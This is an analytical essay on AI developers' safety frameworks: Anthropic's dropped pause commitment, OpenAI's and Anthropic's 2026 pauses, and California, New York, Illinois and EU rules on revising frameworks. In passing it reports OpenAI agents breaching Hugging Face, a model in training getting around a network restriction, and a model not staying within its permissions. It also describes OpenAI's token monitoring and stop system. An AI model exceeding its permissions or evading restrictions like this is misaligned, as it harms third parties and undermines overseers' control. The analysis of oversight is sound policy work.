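Anthropic acted well before it would have needed security against foreign states, which might not have been for another two years. It acted much later on its promise about AI research, removing the lower threshold two weeks after saying that it could hardly rule out having crossed it. The practical loss was small, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and Risk Reports cover similar ground. Still, this is the kind of last-minute change that Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

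When Anthropic published version 2.2 with its "public commitment" in May 2025, Karnofsky had already been arguing for a less binding policy for three months. This was still only a proposal, and the board approved the change shortly before the announcement, according to thezvi. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, says that early discussion of something like version 3 was widely visible to staff in January 2025, as were drafts for at least three months before the release. Outsiders who relied on the promise during that time had no such warning.

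### What staff said the promise meant

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objects that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it wants. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. Some also told him they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it.

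Habryka had been asking because he thought Anthropic had already broken an earlier understanding that it wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. He says employees disputed that and pointed to the policy as the explicit commitment he should hold them to. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom thezvi quotes, similarly says that employees told him in 2022 to worry less because Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier, and later cited the policy instead.

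Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it, so dropping it was right. But he also thinks people should hold a company accountable for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is the best option left.

thezvi agrees, and gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to act on it. He also finds the new position much looser than the old escape clause, which depended on a competitor reaching a threshold. Now Anthropic may pass a threshold first itself, unless it has good evidence about what its competitors will do.

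Others say Anthropic broke a meaningful promise that people had relied on, including in their career decisions. The commenter aysja, whose side thezvi takes, rejects the idea that this was just a living document evolving. aysja argues that readers expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to abandon the principle of stopping when it lacked them.

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accuses Anthropic and its staff of using its promise to pause to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have accepted harder rules. He thinks it plausible that Anthropic also used the promise to attract investors, but he hasn't confirmed this.

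### Karnofsky's request for specifics

Karnofsky accepts that the policy gave people the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. He disputes that the company could change it at any time, because the revision took so much work. He wants such a policy to be somewhat hard to change, but less hard than he found it. He also wants people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that loosening a promise is wrong.

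Karnofsky agrees there is probably some truth in the claim that people made plans based on the promise, but he is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what to whom, and who made important decisions because of it. People keep citing one quotation, Evan Hubinger's reply to a critic about when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger says they misread it, and that he meant the text made the conditions clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. Karnofsky can't recall coming across such promises.

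The request for specifics is fair, and critics have met only part of it. The evidence about what employees said is fairly strong. In addition to the evidence from Habryka and Bloom, Thomas concedes that much of the policy's first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the promise sound far more ironclad than it turned out to be. He says he was among those who showed poor judgement, and that the policy played some role in recruitment.

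According to thezvi, Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on that question, and by April 2026 the market's probability of a pause was near zero.

There is little evidence that people made decisions because of the pause commitment. None of these critics names a person who took a job, declined one or dropped a campaign for regulation because of it. Such people may exist and have reasons to stay quiet, especially if they work at Anthropic. But a few accounts of conversations are not enough to show that many people relied on the promise.

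Karnofsky's wish that people judge changes only on their merits is harder to accept. In Lohmann's model, the government pays the penalty even when an emergency makes breaking its promise the right thing to do. If a good excuse cancelled the penalty, it would not deter a government that could come up with one. thezvi similarly argues that public anger was the policy's enforcement mechanism. Karnofsky treats the anger as a sign that rigid promises don't work, but it may also be a sign that they do, since it penalizes breaking them.

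### Three options

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused when it lacked the safeguards, but it would have fallen behind and, by its own account, lost the ability to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but this would have given it a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and offer other measures instead.

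They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a pause commitment would face public outrage and perhaps regulators, but one that published a report admitting high risk and carried on would not provoke the same reaction. They worry less than other critics because they never thought a pause was likely.

Anthropic could also have combined the options by keeping a narrower promise that it could fulfil, such as not releasing a highly capable model until an outside reviewer had reported on it. Williams and Freund suggest measures of this kind, including a minimum budget for the safety goals and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They consider these a fairly small burden, and none would have required Anthropic to pause for years. Competition alone does not easily explain why Anthropic made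 so few unconditional promises.

### Sorting the reasons

| Argument for the change | Kind of reason | If one doubts Anthropic's motives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule distorted risk assessments | Temptation | Becomes stronger, but points to outside measurement |
| A company in the grey zone can't persuade others to pause | Information | Mostly survives |
| Achievable targets drive more work | Information | Weak, because Anthropic sets the targets |
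| Rivals would carry on | Rivals | Survives as a reason not to pause, but not as news |
| An early change does less harm than a late one | Temptation | Survives, except for the AI research threshold |

Someone who distrusts Anthropic has good reason to believe that it would shade its assessments to avoid a pause. They should also doubt its Risk Reports, because it still wants to sell its models. For a sceptic, the argument about distortion therefore supports using outside evaluators rather than relying on the company's candour. Anthropic moved in that direction in April, when it gave the Trust more power over reviews, but an outside review is still compulsory only if Anthropic has a highly capable model or the Trust asks for one.

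Anthropic's argument about rivals rested on a forecast, since the situation in which it pauses while careless developers race ahead had, in its own words, "not yet arisen". Its employees disagree about whether the forecast was new. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged how favourable the climate for policy and coordination would be by now. Karnofsky says the bad climate did not surprise him. If Bowman is right, Anthropic learned something that justified a revision. If the company as a whole shared Karnofsky's view, it could have made the promise conditional much earlier.

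The argument also implies that if a company can't stop alone because others won't, it should work hard for rules that would stop everyone. How hard it works for them is a fair test of whether it believes the argument. Anthropic writes that the best way to put its industry recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to judge the safety of every frontier developer. Williams and Freund found its lobbying in early 2026 weaker than the argument required, and thezvi complains that its leaders had for years avoided saying plainly how bad the situation was.

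### What the change cost

Anthropic mainly lost trust, mostly among people who follow AI safety closely. thezvi now wants the company to say that it is "intending" to do things, because he no longer accepts the word "committed" from it. In October 2026, eight months after the rewrite took effect, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin still included it in a list of complaints against Anthropic. According to thezvi, Amodei replied at length with a list of things the company had done to its own disadvantage, such as supporting California's AI safety law and delaying its Mythos model.

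The rewrite also took a year of staff effort and brought bad press, including a TIME article that described Anthropic as dropping the central pledge of its safety policy. Anthropic is not known to have lost customers or investors because of it.

The lost trust makes Anthropic's future promises less useful, including any about Risk Reports. The company can recover some of that trust by making sacrifices it hasn't promised to make. In April, thezvi said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

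## The OpenAI and Anthropic pauses of August to November 2026

By the summer of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a firm public commitment to stop work in the situation it was about to face. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February, and OpenAI had promised to halt only for a model rated Critical, a rating it had never given. Even so, both companies held back their most advanced models between August and November. Their conduct shows what developers do when the decision is largely theirs, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

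### OpenAI's actions and its published rule

The table below compares OpenAI's actions with version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Did the framework require it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Stopped work on its model Astra that lacked new security controls | Arguably not yet |
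| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run | No |
| 18 August | Announced wider monitoring and a rewrite of the framework | No |
| 28 August | Started the largest run | No rule on when to restart |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Yes, once it accepted the evidence |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to selected customers | Allowed if OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
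| 20 September | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | No |
| Late September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI says it had concluded the night before, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It called the assessment preliminary and compared it with the precautions it took in 2025 over its models' biology skills, according to Help Net Security.

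The framework applies its strictest duties when a model "reaches" the Critical threshold. OpenAI had only failed to rule that out, so read literally, the framework didn't yet require it to stop anything. A more cautious reading is that a developer unsure whether it has crossed a threshold should act as if it had, in which case OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI took a middle course, listing new controls and stopping only the work that lacked them. Listing the controls also largely removed the requirement to halt, because that requirement lapses once OpenAI has specified which safeguards a Critical model needs.

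Most of the outside experts in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* welcomed the pause, but Nick Mo of Ridge Security Technology argued that limiting access mainly hurts legitimate customers because freely downloadable models already had similar abilities. This is the marginal risk argument. OpenAI could have made a similar argument under its clause on riskier rivals if it could show that another developer's safeguards were weaker, but it tightened its controls instead.

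On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the breach of Hugging Face by the company's agents and the Astra finding as the two reasons for slowing down further. The fullest account of what OpenAI stopped is Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI did smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many other jobs stayed stopped until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff would be unable to proceed during the upgrade.

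Management chose these pauses. The framework bases its requirements on a model's capabilities, not on accidents, and sets no conditions on training below the Critical level, so a company following only its published rule would not have paused.

### Monitoring with a deadline

The new monitoring inspects every token (a word or part of a word) that a model produces during the covered work and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, the research team then has 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If it can't, it is expected to pause the work.

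This is a rule in the economists' sense, with a stated trigger, a time limit and stopping as the default. It resembles the bank-closure trigger in Buol and Vaughan's article, but it binds OpenAI's research teams, not its executives, who can change it. According to IT Home, a Chinese technology site, OpenAI later added a system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

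Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power that OpenAI uses to run the models it monitors. Constantin overstates this as a fifth of the machine. If monitored models hypothetically used a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would raise the total by 5 percent. The framework didn't clearly oblige OpenAI to do this monitoring. Version 2 calls for protection against a model taking harmful actions on its own initiative before the model is widely used inside the company, but the model that broke into Hugging Face was being tested. OpenAI wasn't monitoring it because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

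### A rewrite with no published text

OpenAI announced the monitoring and the rewrite of its framework on the same day. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it. OpenAI said it wanted to bring its safeguards for training and release together and to better account for future models and the systems they run in. Both news accounts date most of the framework to 2023, but OpenAI had replaced the 2023 text only sixteen months before the announcement.

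OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September, rated the model Critical under the existing framework, before the company had finished rewriting its safety rules. A quick edit of the definition might have avoided that rating. The timing of the rewrite had looked suspicious, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had linked it to the approaching thresholds on the first day.

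No new version was publicly known by the start of December, but OpenAI had described parts of what it might contain in blog posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It also said OpenAI should now train frontier models without live internet access.

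OpenAI became stricter in practice, especially about training, but it is still unknown whether its promises will be stricter. The November post says that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group but does not specify who decides when a review is necessary. The group's role matters more because of a dispute about the staff who support it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

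The most important question about the new version is whether it keeps the promise to halt. If OpenAI has now settled which safeguards a Critical model needs, the halt has served its purpose, and removing it would not by itself loosen the framework. Replacing it with a list of safeguards that the advisory group could declare sufficient in any combination would. Until the new text appears, outsiders have the old framework, which OpenAI is replacing, and several blog posts, which it can revise without any procedure. A compliance document that OpenAI (2026) published in May also relies on the old framework, calling it the foundation of the company's approach to severe risks.

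### Release, a second stop and a model held back

OpenAI released Astra to selected customers less than four weeks after first warning about the model. It limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The framework allows this speed because it sets no minimum wait.

The September stop followed another incident, in which a model in training got around a network restriction. The stop lasted 11 days, and OpenAI itself decided when to end it. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later cited the stop as an example of a safety decision that hurt the company competitively, but they didn't quantify the harm.

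GPT-6.1 Astra is the one case in which the published rule probably required holding back. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release because it didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. If the new model was at least as capable as Astra, the framework barred its release until OpenAI had adequate protection against harm the model might do on its own initiative, though executives could still have declared the protections adequate. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back, and gave this as an example of needing more time to meet its standards.

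### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic updated the non-binding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), one goal was to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments should support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, covering their funding, access and independence. Anthropic also aims to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, and will explain why if it decides not to.

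The January goal reflects the idea that policies against releasing dangerous models may need a companion policy on the pace of research. This would fill a gap in the existing frameworks. Most of them concern a particular model at a particular level, so a company could follow them perfectly while each model helped build the next one faster.

Goals like these are easy to check, since a document either appears by a date or doesn't. If Anthropic quietly moved a deadline, the change should also show up in its public archive, although Anthropic decides which changes are big enough to record. But the January goal is only a plan to publish a policy, so Anthropic could meet it on time without slowing down at all.

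### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would give the company time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment (its tendency to act as people intend). He said he would extend the delay if progress fell short.

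Some headlines called this a pause in the release of Anthropic's latest model, which confuses separate decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on two others: Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and it had limited its staff's use of another model while it improved its monitoring.

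According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to safety and security work, with no end date, and more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. Mathur adds that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The transfers may be the most convincing part of the pause, because a company can restart a training run in a day but can't as quickly make up the model-building work its best engineers missed.

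Amodei calls these steps voluntary and hopes to formalise them "over time". He didn't claim that Anthropic was in either of the two situations where its policy still promises a delay. This delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied, whereas the old policy would have tied a pause to a security standard.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It adds that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a recent decision to delay pre-training by more than a month. The post treats this as a sign that the delay was old news, but also as a reason to believe it, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

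METR, SecureBio and Accenture have evaluators inside Anthropic who might be able to confirm the dates. thezvi thinks the AI companies haven't given such evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied, because they want to protect trade secrets.

Amodei calls the loss of six weeks substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. The loss looks larger in light of METR's autumn study of Anthropic. As Tech Trenches summarises it, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, six weeks of progress equals roughly 8 to 18 weeks at the previous year's pace.

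This is an upper limit, though. Researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, and Anthropic can use them when training starts. The chips reserved for the run can do other work in the meantime. The delay also did not affect the products Anthropic was selling. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

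### How much the 14-day wait costs

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on its successor, and he may lengthen it. He wants legislation to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

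The cost depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose researchers work g times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of D days they use the old model, so they lose

D × (1 − 1/g)

days of work at the new pace. The figures below are rounded, and the values of g are invented.

| Speed-up from the new model (g) | Loss from 14 days | Loss from 60 days | Loss from 90 days |
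| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

If the company already needs ten days to test a new model before letting staff use it, the 14-day rule adds only four days, and the loss is even smaller.

The wait therefore delays progress only a little while new models are modestly better than old ones, but a lot once they speed research up dramatically. The wait matters most for safety at that later stage, because it gives people time to examine a model before it shapes the next one, but a company would also most want to shorten it then. Anthropic's willingness to accept 14 days now is weak evidence of whether it would accept them when each day of waiting means losing most of a day's progress.

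The exemption also leaves a loophole, because teaching a model to find flaws in software may count as security work but could also make the next model more capable. Anthropic itself decides what counts, and Tech Trenches notes that the company hasn't said anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model.

### One day's share price

Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise alone doesn't establish that investors reward caution, or even that they don't punish it.

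The rise is weak evidence for either claim. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were already volatile before the essay. In the previous week they fell below the listing price of $83 but ended at $91.88, a gain of more than 10 percent. Nolan reports that the shares opened about 7 percent higher, so less than half of the day's gain came at the opening, when investors first reacted to the essay. Tech Trenches says MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces funds that track them to buy the shares. If the prospectus had already disclosed the delay, investors had also had a month to take it into account.

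Even if the essay moved the share price, it contained much besides the delay. Amodei also proposed laws that a large listed company could afford to obey more easily than a start-up, and shareholders may have liked that more than the six-week delay. The evidence so far covers one company on one day. A proper test would compare the share prices of several companies with the wider market on days when each announced an unexpected delay.

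The price jump wouldn't settle the argument about discretion anyway. If investors did reward the delay, it cost Anthropic's owners nothing, and a company needs little resolve to do something that raises its share price.

### Restraint by choice

These pauses support the case for discretion in one clear way. OpenAI wrote its framework to deal with dangerous abilities and hadn't anticipated that a model would do serious damage from inside a test, so its managers used their discretion to stop work that the framework would have let continue. This is the value of responding to a shock in the small model of inflation. Anthropic also delayed its next model, nine months after dropping the promise that might have forced it to, so a company may still pause without a commitment to do so.

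OpenAI reported that its tighter security caused significant costs and delays to its research. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. This is the strongest example of restraint that hurt a company, though the estimate of the loss is Amodei's own. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances force its decision.

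A less generous reading is that companies show restraint as long as they lose little by it. OpenAI's stops in August and September lasted days or weeks and followed security failures, when carrying on as before would also have hurt the company. Both companies slowed down within the same few months, so neither gave the other a long head start, although neither could count on that beforehand.

An example shows how the two readings can both be right. Suppose a five-week pause prevents expected damage of 100 in the first week, then 80, 60, 40 and 20 in the weeks that follow. The company bears a fifth of any damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, and each week of the pause costs it 11. Pausing saves the company 20, 16 and 12 in the first three weeks but only 8 in the fourth, so it pauses for three weeks. Counting everyone's losses, all five weeks are worthwhile, because even the fifth prevents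 20 in damage at a cost of 11.

Now suppose a competitor launches a strong new product and the cost of pausing rises to 18 a week. The company ends its pause after one week, although five weeks would still be best for everyone. It paused because pausing was in its interest, and that interest shrank faster than the public's, even though nobody broke a promise or misjudged the risk.

The autumn pauses can't show how far real companies follow this pattern, because both readings predict short pauses when the commercial cost is moderate. The readings differ when the cost is high. A clear test would come if, in January 2027, Anthropic's security work were unfinished and a rival were already selling a better model. Amodei has said he would extend the delay if dissatisfied, and he wrote more broadly that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi sees no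 explanation of why Amodei expects to notice that and then act on it. John Strand, who owns a security firm, made a similar point about the whole industry, telling Infosecurity Magazine that its leaders had warned others for more than a year about the need for safeguards they hadn't put in place themselves.

Companies announce the pauses they make, but seldom the occasions when someone proposed a pause and management decided against it, so a record made up only of announcements will make discretion look better than it is.

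Even a well-chosen pause is less useful to others making plans than a promise would be. In July, neither a rival deciding whether to slow down nor a legislator had reason to expect that OpenAI would stop work in August. Repeated pauses could create such expectations, and they now seem frequent enough to build a reputation, but only if people can also see when a company fails to pause. The evaluators inside each company could help by publishing the planned and actual start dates of large training runs, which would reveal little about the models.

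## Laws that require developers to explain a change of framework

OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to begin and end their 2026 pauses, but California law already governed their written promises. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later, and the European Union has a code of practice with its own rules on revision. None of these rules flatly forbids a developer to weaken its framework, though the European code comes closest.

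### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires "large frontier developers" to publish a framework on their websites. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, counting their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and secures its model weights, and the developer must comply with it. The law doesn't prescribe the thresholds or the safeguards, so a developer could set its thresholds very high and probably still have a lawful framework.

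A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute doesn't define "material modification", so the developer first judges which changes count. Anthropic's 2025 change to the insider rule altered a few words in a footnote, and its lawyers might have argued that the change was material or that it wasn't.

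SB 53 allows a developer to loosen its framework, or even delete its strongest promise, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change. The law sets no standard for the justification, so "our competitors don't do this" would probably be enough.

The 30 days also run from the date of the change, so a developer can explain a change after it takes effect. If SB 53 had applied when Anthropic narrowed its insider rule, the company could have waited until three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4 to explain the change. Anthropic's own amendment procedure is stricter on this point because it requires publication before a change takes effect. The 30 days do not start while a developer is still drafting, so OpenAI could announce a rewrite in August 2026 and publish no new text by December without missing a deadline, provided it kept following the old version.

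SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A company that meant its commitment and later changed its mind didn't lie, so breaking the commitment doesn't obviously count as making a false statement.

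Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten and a half minutes. Only the attorney general can sue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, for example whether a month without a promised safeguard is one violation or thirty.

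### Open revision and silent departure

California's SB 53 fines a developer that departs from its framework, but not one that revises the framework first. The law therefore makes it riskier to quietly ignore a promise, but does little to deter a developer from publicly withdrawing one. It is still an improvement on voluntary frameworks, which a company can ignore or withdraw without legal consequences.

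Outsiders rarely see when a developer departs from its framework without disclosing it, so the law relies partly on staff. It protects employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the redactions and keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator can check it later.

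### New York, Illinois and the European code

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it uses the same words as California's law on writing, following and publishing a framework, and developers must republish the text with a justification after material changes. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which describes the final amendment before it passed, reports a 30-day deadline for republishing. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, write that a new state office will be able to make rules. That office might settle what "material" means, which California left open.

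Illinois's SB 315 has the same 30-day rule and adds an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and give the report itself to the state (Cooley, 2026).

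The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories must attach a changelog to every update of their framework, explaining how and why they changed it, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the change. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office therefore learns more about a change than the public in California would, but the public in Europe may learn less.

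| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Changes that need explaining | Material ones | Material ones | Material ones | All |
| Deadline | 30 days, to the public | 30 days, to the public | 30 days, to the public | Five business days, to the regulator |
| Outside check on compliance | Only if the attorney general investigates | Only if the state investigates | Annual independent audit | AI Office |
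| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

The European code also limits what a framework may contain. A signatory must keep its framework at least "state of the art" and may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The signatory writes the criteria for that judgement, so it could still relax them, but it couldn't do what Anthropic did in its voluntary policy and drop the principle of holding back a model with unacceptable risks.

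The European code and California's SB 53 both make it harder than OpenAI's clause does for a developer to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a careless rival. Under the European code, a developer can do less outside testing if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". That may be a competitor's model if the developer knows enough about it, but an unsafe one doesn't reduce the testing required. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. But it may still put a clause like OpenAI's in its framework, and lowering its safeguards under that clause would then count as compliance.

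### What each requirement adds

A notice period would directly reduce the temptation to change a framework to suit the moment, but none of these laws requires one. Kydland and Prescott suggested in 1977 that new economic rules should take effect only after a two-year delay, so that officials could not easily change them for short-term reasons. Two years would be far too long for AI safety tests, but judging by the dates of Anthropic's 2025 changes, a month or two would often be enough. A law could require notice only for loosening safeguards and let developers tighten them at once.

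A stated reason helps outsiders tell a correction from an excuse, a distinction that Bordo and Kydland thought decided how much credibility a government lost. SB 53's rule on false statements strengthens the requirement to give a reason. If executives say they dropped a safeguard because new tests showed it was useless, but internal emails show they did so to meet a launch date, the attorney general might have a case, whereas a true reason carries no legal risk even if it is weak.

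Illinois auditors will assess whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, while California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties. An outside auditor can check whether a developer changed its practice before it amended its framework. Suppose a developer stops applying a safeguard in March and amends its framework in June to match. The June text alone would not reveal the three months of non-compliance, but an auditor with access to the year's records could find them. The auditor will not assess whether the amendment was wise.

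A fine penalizes the company that breaks the promise, which is where a penalty helps most in the small model of inflation. But $1 million is so little to a large developer that the publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt it more. Only the European maximum, which is $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion, is large enough to matter by itself.

### Why a developer may promise less

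These laws penalise developers for breaking promises that they write themselves, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer is considering a promise that outside experts will test every model before release. It values the trust this would earn at $2 million and sees a 30 percent chance of breaking the promise once. If the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is $300,000 and the promise is worth making. If the fine is $10 million, the expected penalty is $3 million and the developer leaves the promise out. The public then loses a safeguard that the developer had a 70 percent chance of maintaining in full. The developer could also make the promise vaguer, for example by promising outside tests "where appropriate".

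A short framework that a company follows may be more useful than a long one that it doesn't. But raising the fine works reliably only if the law also sets minimum requirements that developers can't leave out, and the American state laws mostly list topics to cover instead.

Anthropic may be an example of this problem. Williams and Freund note that the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as proof that Anthropic will write one submission for the law and another "for real", and he worries that companies could treat any legally required risk report the same way.

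The two documents also have an innocent explanation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy in February 2026, so that policy alone might no longer have satisfied the law. Fear of fines under SB 53 can't have started the move to drop the pause commitment, because Karnofsky began arguing for it in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law.

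Even so, keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework weakens the law. If only the compliance framework counts, Anthropic had no duty under SB 53 to justify its controversial removal of its pause commitment, though it published its reasons anyway. The attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy is also a framework, since SB 53 defines one as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk. That argument is stronger against OpenAI, because its compliance document relies on the Preparedness Framework. No court is known to have considered the question.

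The separation can also help the public, because a company may be bolder in a document that carries less legal risk. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports, but it confidentially sends California's Office of Emergency Services the summaries of risks from internal use that SB 53 requires, normally every three months. Williams and Freund think the reports and summaries contain broadly similar information. Having a separate voluntary policy and compliance framework therefore doesn't show that Anthropic promised the state less. Better evidence would be a firm commitment in the voluntary policy, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval of certain Risk Reports, that is missing from the compliance framework.

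### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. The nearest case is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

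CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition but doesn't mention SB 53. Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That could cost the company far more than a $1 million fine. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

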